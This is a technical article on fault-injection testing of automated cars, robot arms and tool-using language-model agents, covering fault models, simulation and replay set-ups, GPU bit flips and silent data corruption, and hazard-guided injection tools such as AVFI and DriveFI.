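# Testing the perception and command channels of AI agents with injected faults, simulation and replay

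## What is tested and how a fault is injected

Fault injection is a method of testing in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault into a running system and observe what happens. It began with computer hardware and ordinary software, and testers now apply it to automated cars, robots and software agents, which act on the output of trained components. In these systems, learned perception is a trained component that turns sensor data into an estimate of the world, or directly into an action. A command channel is any path that carries instructions or actions, such as a brake signal, a spoken request, or the message in which a booking system confirms a change.

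Engineers inject faults because real ones are too rare to wait for. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) notes that a program with built-in protection against memory errors encounters so few of them under normal conditions that its operator learns almost nothing about the protection. Similarly, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a carmaker would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Other road users would bear the risk during that driving.

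### A braking car and a booking agent

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of an automated car. A camera captures the scene, and a perception network estimates from the image that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. A planner uses that estimate to compute a path that ends short of the pedestrian, and a controller converts the path into a brake command, which travels over the car's internal network to the brakes. The car slows, the next image shows the pedestrian from a new position, and the cycle repeats. Some cars have no separate planner and instead use a single trained network that maps images directly to steering and braking.

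A tester can interfere at every link. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, built an injector around CARLA, an open driving simulator. CARLA rendered a town and sent the picture from one forward-facing camera, along with the car's speed and location, to a driving network. The network returned a command and CARLA applied it to the virtual car. Their injector works at these points:

- the scene and the camera, by adding fog or altering the image before the network receives it;
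- the perception network, by adding noise to its weights (the numbers that training has set);
- the processor, by flipping bits or holding them at a fixed value;
- the brake command, by corrupting it on its way to the car;
- the links between components, by delaying, dropping or reordering data.

The simulation ran at 15 frames per second, so a command delayed by 30 frames arrived two seconds late. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time.

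A software agent has the same kind of loop. Its trained component is a language model, which acts by calling tools, programs that look things up or change records. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an airline case in which a customer asks the agent to change an existing reservation. The instruction enters the model's context, and the model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the reservation number and the new flight. The airline's system runs the call and returns a tool result. Based on that result, the model writes either another call or a reply to the customer.

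Testers inject faults at points along the same path. They can garble the customer's instruction. At the tool call, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) substitutes an argument that has the right format but the wrong value, then compares the run with a clean run of the same task. *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools and changes the response that a call returns. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also changes responses, but for calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It reads each call, picks a fault from a repeatable random schedule, forwards the call to the real server, alters the response if a fault is scheduled, and logs what it did. For systems in which several agents work together, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems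 in Software Engineering* (2026) adds injection points where one agent sends a message and where another receives it.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, mostly following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it stays dormant until it produces one.

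In the braking car, a defect in the camera's memory might leave an old image in place of the new one. The defect is the fault and the old image is the error. The camera fails when it sends that image. Its failure is an external fault for the perception network, where it causes a new error, the estimate that the road is clear. The planner then plans no stop, no brake command goes out, and the car hits the pedestrian. The car itself fails only at that last step. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a test report has to state that boundary.

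Many errors never get that far. A radar may also detect the pedestrian and trigger the brakes. An old picture of an empty road does no harm while the road stays empty. Or a fresh image may overwrite the old one before the planner acts. In each case the system has masked the fault. But masking can also conceal the gradual loss of the redundancy that provides it, as Avižienis and colleagues describe. If the radar triggers the brakes in every test run, a tester who counts only collisions will score the camera fault as harmless, even though a later radar fault could leave the car unable to detect the pedestrian.

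The booking agent can go wrong in the same way. In one of the faults that He and colleagues inject, the airline's system does not carry out the update but still returns "success". The false confirmation in the model's context is the error, and it leads to a failure when the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. If the agent reads the reservation back first, it receives evidence against the confirmation and may avoid misinforming the customer. The injected fault is silent, meaning that it delivers a well-formed but wrong value with no error signal, whereas a tool that times out and returns an error message gives the agent something to react to.

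Intent plays no part in these definitions. An attack, in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, is simply a malicious external fault.

Regulators use slightly different words. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. It classes fog, glare and missed detections separately, as hazards without system faults. (This is the 2022 wording; a 2026 amendment by the Commission adapts several definitions.) Jha and colleagues, however, class fog as a data fault. The same foggy image can therefore be a fault in one test report and normal operation in another, which complicates adding up probabilities.

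### Writing down a fault model

A fault model states which signals may go wrong, in what way, when and for how long. Without these details, "corrupt the camera" is too vague for someone else to repeat as a test. A fault model for a frozen camera on the braking car might read as follows.

| Entry | Frozen camera |
|---|---|
| Location | The image stream between the front camera and the perception network |
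| Type | A copy of the last good frame replaces each new frame |
| Timing | Starts one second before the pedestrian leaves the kerb |
| Duration | Two seconds, after which live images resume |

All four entries can change the outcome. With these values, the car loses its view of the pedestrian for one second, in which it travels about 14 metres at 50 km/h. If the same freeze begins three seconds before the pedestrian moves, live images return one second before the pedestrian moves and the fault has no visible effect.

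*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm whose trained model maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Faults were injected into either a camera that viewed the whole scene or one on the wrist. The freeze fault repeated the frame captured when the fault began, which was either at the start of the task or after the gripper had closed. The blackout fault replaced the view with an all-black image. The two faults produced different kinds of dangerous movement even where task success was similarly low. A frozen frame is also the more plausible input, because it is a real image that was correct a moment earlier.

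Faults in both cars and agents can also be divided into wrong content and wrong timing. A tool result with a changed word has wrong content, while a correct result that arrives after the agent has moved on has wrong timing. A frozen camera is a little of both, since its image was right when recorded but is now out of date.

A fault model for agents needs more entries. He et al. hold five things constant: the affected record, the point of injection, everything the agent's model has already received, how long the intervention persists, and the agent's tools and permissions. Even then, repeated runs of one case can diverge, because the agent chooses its next call and so determines which evidence it receives.

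Testers cannot run every fault that a fault model allows. Schirmeier and colleagues consider about the simplest model, a single flipped bit in memory, where the location is the bit and the timing is the processor cycle. A program that runs for one second at one billion cycles per second and uses one mebibyte of memory has about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations of bit and cycle. Trying them all in a simulator that runs as fast as the real chip would take about 266 million years of processor time. Testers therefore run a sample, and the result depends on how they draw it.

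### What is real and what is simulated

The frozen camera can go into a test on a laptop or on a track. Engineers name the set-up after the part of the product that exchanges signals with a simulated environment:

- Model-in-the-loop: both the driving logic and the environment are computational models. Developers use it early, when the logic still changes often.
- Software-in-the-loop: the driving software itself, or a version close to the final one, runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated environment.
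- Hardware-in-the-loop: the vehicle's own control unit runs the final software, and a simulator supplies its inputs and takes its outputs.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a physical vehicle, on a test bed or a track, drives among partly or wholly virtual surroundings.

The choice between software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing affects what an injected fault can reveal. In a software-in-the-loop test, the tester might freeze the camera by overwriting an image in memory. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the stale image can arrive through the control unit's real input, so the test also covers any checks the unit makes on incoming signals.

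Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that names such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which components of a test are real. They describe each experiment by six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), the actuation, and the computer with its driving software. Two hardware-in-the-loop tests may share only the computer and its driving software, with one test using camera images recorded on a street and the other using images from a game engine.

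The European Commission accepts simulation as only part of the evidence for approval, and its rules for physical tests allow testers to induce errors. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. It also requires credible testing, including the use of validated virtual environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

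These set-ups also differ in whether the system's actions change what it receives next, as they do in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop one. Suppose a tester takes a recording of a drive in which a human driver braked for a pedestrian, and freezes the images sent to the perception network for two seconds. This open-loop test can show that the network no longer reports the pedestrian, but it cannot show a collision, because the recorded car brakes whatever the network outputs. In a closed-loop simulation, the virtual car keeps its speed because the brake command is missing, and when live images resume the pedestrian is much closer than in the recording. Agents can be tested in both ways. A tester can give the model a fixed transcript and score its next tool call, or let it work on a live database where each read reflects its earlier writes.

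A digital twin is a simulation calibrated to a particular physical system, such as one robot cell with its own friction and sensor delays. Stricter definitions also require the twin to stay synchronised with that system. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) describes an advantage over a free-standing simulator. When the model is incomplete or out of date, the twin's operators can observe the physical system, or run an experiment on it, and update the model. Twins differ in what information passes between the simulation and the physical system, and in which direction. A twin can narrow the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding physical test, but calling a simulation a digital twin is not evidence that it has done so.

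In a replay test, engineers feed recorded inputs to the system under test, usually to see whether a new version of the software handles an old situation correctly. In a replay attack, an adversary substitutes earlier genuine recordings for live data so that the receiver treats them as current. The data may be identical in both cases, but the engineer knows they are old, while the attacker relies on the receiver not detecting it. A frozen camera has the same effect as a crude replay attack that uses a one-frame recording, and a system that checks whether its images are current has some protection against both. Jha and colleagues also use "replaying" for an injected timing fault in which a network's outputs are replayed after a pause.

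### From injected faults to a probability of failure

Schirmeier and colleagues distinguish two uses of fault injection. A tester who wants to find bugs can inject anything, likely or not, and a crash is informative either way. A tester who wants to state how often a system will fail needs to know how often each fault occurs. The law of total probability connects the two quantities:

**P(failure) = Σ P(f) × P(failure given f)**, summed over all faults f on the list.

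P(f) is the probability that fault f occurs during some unit of use, such as one trip. P(failure given f) is the probability that the system fails once f has occurred. Injection estimates the second factor. The formula requires that at most one fault occurs at a time, that the list is complete, and that its entries do not overlap. If "frozen camera" and "outdated image" both appear on the list, the sum counts some failures twice.

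The following numbers are invented. An automated car can suffer two faults, and testers have injected each of them in 1,000 simulated trips.

| Fault | P(f) per trip | Injected runs that ended in a collision | P(failure given f) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | 0.0001 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Lost brake message | 0.001 | 5 of 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.000005 |

The sum is 0.000025, or one collision in 40,000 trips. The rarer fault, a frozen camera, contributes four fifths of it. If cameras in service freeze ten times as often as the testers assumed, the sum rises to 0.000205, about eight times as much, even though the injection results are unchanged. The testers could also have missed a third fault, such as a camera knocked slightly out of line. If that fault occurs on one trip in 1,000 and leads to a collision in a tenth of those cases, it adds 0.0001 to the original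 sum, making the true figure 0.000125, five times the calculated one. More runs with the two listed faults would not reveal the omission.

The second factor can mislead when used alone. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a tiny program that prints two letters. It runs for eight cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 128 possible bit flips, of which 48 (37.5%) spoil the output. When they add four do-nothing instructions at the start, the number of possible flips rises to 192, but still only 48 are harmful, so the share drops to 25%. The program is exactly as likely as before to print the wrong letters, because a longer run leaves more time for a flip to occur. In one of their real benchmarks, this effect made a protective measure seem to help when they compared percentages, even though the absolute count of failures was more than five times that of the unprotected version.

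Assuming one fault at a time is safe for flipped bits. For the one-second program above, the same paper gives a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ for a single flip and 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ for two. The assumption is not safe for cars and agents. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system failure often turns out to result from several coexisting faults, and a single cause, such as a burst of electromagnetic radiation, can produce errors in several components at once. The list therefore needs separate entries for such combinations.

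Schirmeier and colleagues could also set the probability of failure without a fault to zero, since their programs print the right output whenever the memory is sound. A system with learned perception can fail even without a fault. One of the robot models that Suh and colleagues tested completed only 95.3% of a set of simulated tasks with both cameras working normally. A sum for such a system needs another term, for runs without a fault, to include those failures.

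P(f) has to come from field records, repair data or hardware measurements, not from the injection experiment. Such records exist for memory chips. The three large studies that Schirmeier and colleagues cite put the rate between 0.044 and 0.066 flipped bits per megabit per billion hours of operation, which is close agreement for chips from different manufacturers.

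## Injected bit flips compared with faults in real hardware

Error rates for memory chips count flipped bits in storage. Perception networks run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, however, and much of such a chip is arithmetic and control circuitry. This circuitry can produce a wrong number even when every stored bit is correct. Testers still mostly inject single bit flips because they are easy to inject. Beam experiments, circuit simulations and data-centre records show how much this fault model differs from real hardware faults.

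A neutron from the atmosphere can change the state of a transistor. In a memory cell, this flips a bit. In arithmetic circuitry, it causes a brief spike of current, and a register that captures the spike holds a wrong value. Such a fault is transient, so repeating the calculation gives the correct result. Faults from manufacturing defects or wear are permanent, and engineers often model them as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. A stuck wire corrupts only calculations in which it should carry the other value, so a defective chip can give correct results most of the time.

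Many chips protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra check bits that usually let the chip repair one flipped bit in a stored word and report two. ECC does not cover the arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes this gap on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. If a particle flips a bit of a sum inside the multiplication circuitry, the chip stores the wrong sum in ECC-protected memory as if it were correct. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is the hardware form of the silent fault.

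### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the digits, and the exponent gives the power of two that multiplies them. Take a network weight of 0.75, which is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The hardware adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so it stores 126, or 01111110 in binary. One flipped bit then has these effects:

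| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

The network multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to many others. An error in the weight's eighth decimal place barely changes the sum. If the weight shrinks to almost zero, the sum effectively loses one term. If the weight becomes 10³⁸, its product is far larger than all the other terms, and the next layer receives a number unrelated to the image.

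Only one of the 32 bits does this kind of damage. Another 23 are mantissa bits, and flipping one of them changes the value by at most half, so most random flips do little.

### Injection in software, in a simulated circuit and on a chip

The easiest place to inject a fault is the software framework that runs the network. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early general tool for doing this in TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks. The tool copies the model's chain of operations and lets any operation in the copy return a corrupted result, such as a flipped bit, a random value or all zeros. The tester then compares the final output with that of a clean run.

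Chen and colleagues tested 11 models with 10,000 injections per configuration. When they flipped one bit per run, a model that predicts steering angles produced wrong outputs more often than the image classifiers did. A classifier's answer stays the same as long as the right label keeps the highest score, but the steering model outputs the angle itself, so a disturbance in that output is an error.

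A software injector is fast and gives access to every intermediate value of the network, but it doesn't model the chip. TensorFI assumes that a fault corrupts only the output of an operation, leaves the weights intact and does not recur. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), who built *MRFI*, a later tool for PyTorch, write that it remains unclear how errors injected into a network's values relate to hardware faults, and they calibrate MRFI against more detailed simulations. They also cite an earlier injector, Ares, whose results agreed with measurements on silicon, so the results of software injection can be trusted if someone has checked them.

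In a circuit-level simulation, the tester can flip one register at one clock cycle and follow the resulting error. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products in 32-bit registers called accumulators. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the network's answer, but flips in the accumulators changed it in up to about 25% of cases for a small network that reads handwritten digits. An accumulator can hold much larger numbers than an 8-bit register and holds them for longer, so a flip can cause a larger error and has more time to occur.

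The worst figure also depended on the network. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, it was about 2.5% on the same digits and about 30% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, since LeNet classified 98.6% of the digits correctly but only 70.8% of the photographs, and a small error more easily changes an uncertain decision. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the accuracy, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

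Circuit-level simulation needs the chip's design, which manufacturers rarely publish, and it is slow. One matrix-multiplication experiment on a simulated GPU would take about 480,000 hours, or 55 years, according to the neutron-beam study described below.

Testers can also disturb a real chip with particles or electromagnetic pulses. This can affect circuits that software cannot address, but they see only the output and cannot tell where the error began.

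### GPUs in a neutron beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) combined all three levels. The team placed Nvidia GPUs in neutron beams at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain and at Los Alamos in the United States. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with a natural rate at sea level of 13 per square centimetre per hour. The total exposure corresponds to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. By design, fewer than one run in 1,000 went wrong, because the team could not have scaled the results down to natural conditions if two particles had often corrupted the same run.

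The older Tesla K40 GPU ran two object detectors (YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN) and the image classifier ResNet. The newer Tesla V100 ran the detector YOLOv3 in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Each network ran for at least 24 hours, and watchdogs restarted the program or the computer after a crash. The team called a silent error tolerable if it changed the output numbers but not the detections or labels, and critical if, for example, a pedestrian disappeared from the detections or a nonexistent object appeared in them.

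Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration. With ECC on, silent errors in YOLOv1 fell by only 21%, and the critical share of them rose from 8% to 61%. If both figures are right, critical errors became about six times as frequent. ECC has no obvious way of causing that, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The paper concludes only that ECC removes mostly tolerable errors and fails to reduce the critical ones.

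The reason lies in matrix multiplication, which made up 70% to 86% of the networks' operations. When the team ran it alone in the beam, a single particle usually corrupted several elements of the result, sometimes a whole rectangle. A GPU splits a large matrix into tiles and processes them with groups of 32 threads called warps. If a particle strikes the circuitry that schedules a warp, all 32 threads can return wrong values. ECC protects registers and caches but not this circuitry.

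Earlier circuit-level simulations of a GPU had shown the same pattern, and the team turned it into four fault models for software injection:

- one flipped bit in the result of one instruction;
- a random value in place of that result;
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp;
- zeros in all 32 threads of a warp.

The study injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3 for each number format. The combined set of faults caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single bit flips alone in 32-bit arithmetic, and 3.53 times as many in 16-bit arithmetic. The injection percentages below are calculated from ratios in the paper.

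| Source of faults | Critical errors, 16-bit | Critical errors, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flips | about 7% | about 3% |
| All four fault models together | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

A flipped bit always corrupted exactly one element of a matrix product, usually by a small amount. Faults across a whole warp corrupted rectangular blocks of elements, as the beam did, and the following layers spread the damage. The richer fault model closed the gap with the beam results mainly because it included large wrong values, and only partly because it corrupted more elements. Writing zeros across a whole warp changed YOLOv3's output in 4.0% of 32-bit runs, close to the 2.9% for single flips. Writing random values across a whole warp caused critical errors in 50.1%, and a single random value did so in 39.0%.

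TensorFI gave the opposite ranking, with random values doing less harm than flipped bits. Chen and colleagues suspect their random-number generator produced only small deviations. So a fault model that lists "random value" is incomplete unless the tester also states the range.

The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. To save time, the team injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam. The combined figure pools equal numbers of faults from the four fault models, though the beam data don't show that the four occur equally often. The beam percentage is also a share of silent errors, because nobody can count the particles that had no effect, while the injection percentage appears to be a share of all injected faults. These problems don't explain why the single bit flip produced far fewer critical errors than the other injected faults,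 since all of them were tested on the same images and counted the same way.

### A disturbance that lasts until the model is reloaded

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) used single electromagnetic pulses instead of neutron beams, which are expensive, to test a small commercial accelerator of the kind that developers put in robots and research vehicles. The accelerator ran three image classifiers, with 256 trials for each combination of classifier and timing and 512 images in each trial.

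In many trials nothing changed, in some accuracy fell slightly, and in others the device hung. In 18% to 31% of trials, accuracy collapsed from above 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the operators reloaded the model. The device reported success with every answer, though in some of these cases it assigned every image to the same class. The collapse also occurred when the pulse arrived while the device was idle with a model already loaded, so a check at loading time would have missed it.

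This contradicts an assumption built into TensorFI. The pulse lasted only an instant, but the error remained, probably in the stored weights, the instructions or the configuration (the data do not show which). A fault model that includes how long the disturbance lasts but not how long its effect lasts would describe a camera network as wrong for one image, when it may be wrong for the rest of the trip. Periodically testing the network on a fixed reference image can catch many such collapses.

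Kučerák and colleagues tested one device and aimed at spots they had chosen because faults were common there, so the percentages are not field error rates. They present the method as a stand-in for transient disturbances in general, but say it cannot replace a beam test for predicting how often errors occur.

### Silent corruption in data centres

The best recent records of fault rates in actual use come from companies that train large language models on thousands of GPUs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector during training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents of silent corruption, which they traced to 13 faulty GPUs. This is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly 500 per billion. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 10 failures per billion hours for the most demanding level of the car-safety standard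 ISO 26262. The gap is large enough to justify including silent corruption among the faults used to estimate a failure probability, even though the consequences, chips and workloads differ between the two settings.

All 18 incidents came from permanent faults that recurred on the same GPUs. Most GPUs had no detected incident and a few were wrong repeatedly, so an average rate is misleading. Even permanent faults could not always be reproduced on demand. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times and only one run diverged. They then repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the wrong results were a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity. The fault also appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

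*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance, so the two sets may overlap. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% surfaced around a year after installation, which points to ageing. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. When the team replayed the workload that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others once in 100 million replays. A car's start-up self-test would also have difficulty catching a defect that depends on the data.

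Silent data corruption affects hardware from more than one manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of Meta's move to AMD GPUs, lists it among the new failure modes that Meta's engineers had to resolve on AMD's MI350X.

### Current chips and number formats

The neutrons in the beam study cause transient errors, while the incidents in the ByteDance records came from lasting defects. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated one kind of lasting defect, stuck wires. Most of them worked at Nvidia, and they had access to a gate-level model of a production-class data-centre GPU. They simulated the faults in this model while it ran 63 small test programs, which took more than three million simulator hours.

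About half of the wrong values (50.68%) were zeros, mostly because a fault in the control circuitry had stopped a calculation from running. Infinities and "not a number" values, which software checks commonly look for, made up 1.01%. The rest were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of those had just one. Exponent bits flipped least often because the circuitry that handles them is simpler, so the most harmful flips in the table for the weight of 0.75 are also the rarest, at least for this type of fault.

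The case against the single bit flip therefore also holds for newer hardware and for permanent faults. It is less clear whether the beam study's equal mix of fault models applies there. YOLOv3 tolerated zeros well, so if half of all wrong values are zeros, a mix that reflects this could disrupt the network less than the equal mix did. This is a guess, because Tung and colleagues did not run a perception network. They recommend that software injectors draw wrong values from the measured distributions, separately for each hardware unit, and place them at the regular spacing that the GPU's groups of 32 threads produce.

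Number formats have changed since the beam study. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 gives 49,152 in FP16, the 16-bit format the V100 used. In BF16, a 16-bit format now common in training, the same flip gives about 2.6 × 10³⁸, as it does in 32-bit arithmetic, because BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens the mantissa. If 0.75 is stored as an 8-bit integer in steps of 1/128, the worst flip gives only −0.25. But 8-bit arithmetic is still vulnerable, because the hardware adds up the products in 32-bit accumulators, where Jonckers and colleagues found the most harmful flips. The H100 also uses 32-bit accumulators for 8-bit products, and no ECC covers the addition. In the accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, a later step clips an oversized sum to the largest 8-bit value, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

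The factor of 8.66 applies to one detector running in 32-bit arithmetic on a V100, and it was only 3.53 in FP16 on the same chip. None of these studies beam-tested a perception network that uses BF16 or 8-bit numbers on a current GPU, so the size of the underestimate is unknown for such systems.

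## Sensor and perception faults in simulated driving

Failing to detect a pedestrian in one image, which the neutron-beam study classed as a critical error, does not always lead to a collision. The tracker, which links detections from one image to the next, may retain the pedestrian from earlier images, or the car may still have enough distance to brake a moment later. Testers therefore run the complete driving system in a closed-loop simulator, inject a fault and observe what the car does. They have to choose where to inject it and which of the many possible faults are worth simulating.

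### Raw sensor data or the object list

In a car with a separate planner, perception gives the planner a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and usually a speed. Testers can corrupt the sensor data that perception uses to build this list, or change the list itself.

To simulate a cracked lens, a tester draws cracks on every image the simulator renders. For LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances by timing reflected pulses, the tester removes, shifts or adds points in the scanner's point cloud. Both methods test the perception network as well as the planner. However, the network receives rendered images instead of photographs, and *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which trained perception models transferred poorly between synthetic and real data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the cause may be the rendering rather than the crack.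 Simulating the sensors also takes so much computing power that the test may not run in real time, which was one reason *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed leaving them out.

The replacement is a perception error model. *CoPEM* (2022) describes how the model takes the simulator's true list of objects and their positions and returns a flawed one, in which an object may be in the wrong position or missing. The planner then drives using the flawed list.

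Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such a model to the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives with the true positions of surrounding objects. They replayed the recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its object list with the true one. They divided the car's surroundings into cells of 30 degrees by 10 metres, with four levels of visibility. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated how often Apollo starts or stops detecting an object and how large its errors in the object's distance and direction are.

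It matters how misses start and stop, because they come in runs. Suppose perception misses an object in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row starting at a given image would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. A tracker can keep following an object through one missed detection, but it may drop the object after five.

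Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo 500 times in each of nine combinations of sensors and traffic. With cameras alone, Apollo could not drive safely when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The main cause was a large error in the pedestrian's position, which a simple detection rate would not measure.

The error model leaves out the perception network, so it cannot show whether a cracked lens would cause a given error in the object list. A model fitted to ordinary recordings reproduces only the kinds of errors found in them, so adding the effects of a cracked lens would require recording drives with one. This model also never adds a nonexistent object or labels a cyclist as a car. The method cannot test a car that maps images directly to steering, because such a car has no object list to change.

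### Random and hazard-guided injection

In the simplest search, the tester picks a fault, a location and a starting time at random, runs the simulation, records the outcome and repeats. In AVFI, Jha and colleagues score such runs by the share of trips completed in time, traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre, and the time from injection to a violation. A longer time gives the car more opportunity to correct itself.

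Random timing wastes many runs, because a wrong radar reading does little harm on an empty road. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, used a hazard analysis to choose the moment. They tested openpilot, open-source software that keeps certain production cars in their lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their method had three steps:

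1. List the hazards, which were following too closely, stopping for no reason and leaving the lane.
2. Work out when each command would be unsafe. Accelerating, for example, is unsafe when the car is less than about two to three seconds behind another vehicle and closing in.
3. Make that situation the trigger, so that the injector waits for it and corrupts the inputs as long as it lasts.

Rubaiyat and colleagues ran 5,640 guided and 5,640 random injections. The trigger situation arose in only 3,678 of the guided runs, and 1,316 of those (35.8%) ended in a hazard. The random injections all took effect and caused 1,634 hazards (29.0%). A guided fault was more likely to cause a hazard once active, but random injection found more hazards for the same number of runs.

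The comparison also mixes timing with duration. A guided fault stopped when the dangerous situation ended, while a random one lasted until the end of the simulation. This may explain why guidance helped with some faults and not with others, as these shares of active faults that ended in a hazard show:

| Fault | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the camera image | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Mud or snow on the lens | 51.4% | 37.0% |
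| Fog in the camera image | 0% | 0.5% |
| Wrong lane position in the vision output | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Random errors in the radar output | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Vehicle ahead missing from the radar output | 8.3% | 32.5% |

The table also shows why it matters where a fault is injected. Wrong lane positions written directly into the vision output nearly always led to a hazard, whereas the lane detector still produced usable positions from foggy images. Injecting faults only at the output could not have revealed this. The fog result does not carry over to the real product, however, because openpilot's own lane detector was not public, so the researchers built a small substitute and fed it recorded road images.

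In 30.5% of the hazards from guided injection, openpilot gave the driver no alert. When it did give one, the average time between alert and hazard was 2.7 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. The average driver reaction time is 1.8 seconds, so Rubaiyat and colleagues conclude that drivers generally had enough time to react. These are averages, however, and some alerts may still have come too late.

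### DriveFI and its 561 critical faults

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-made triggers with a trained model. The paper's tool, DriveFI, uses a safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. In one example, another car changes lanes in front of the automated car, and the margin shrinks from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking can no longer prevent a collision, though the same fault a few seconds earlier might have had no consequence.

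DriveFI looks for such moments as follows:

1. It runs a scenario without a fault and records the variables of the driving software at every camera frame.
2. For each frame, it considers 41 possible faults, each of which sets one output to a wrong value, such as full throttle or "no obstacle".
3. A Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how the variables depend on one another, predicts the car's speed and direction one step after the fault. The team trained it on runs with and without faults.
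4. If the predicted margin is zero or negative, the fault goes on a list of critical faults.
5. The simulator then runs every fault on the list to check the prediction.

In three urban scenarios with Apollo, selecting 561 faults took less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours and confirmed 460 as hazards, 95% of which were accidents involving a pedestrian. Testing every fault in one of these scenarios would have taken 615 days. Several weeks of random injection, about 5,000 runs, produced no hazards, which made the study a prominent argument for guided search.

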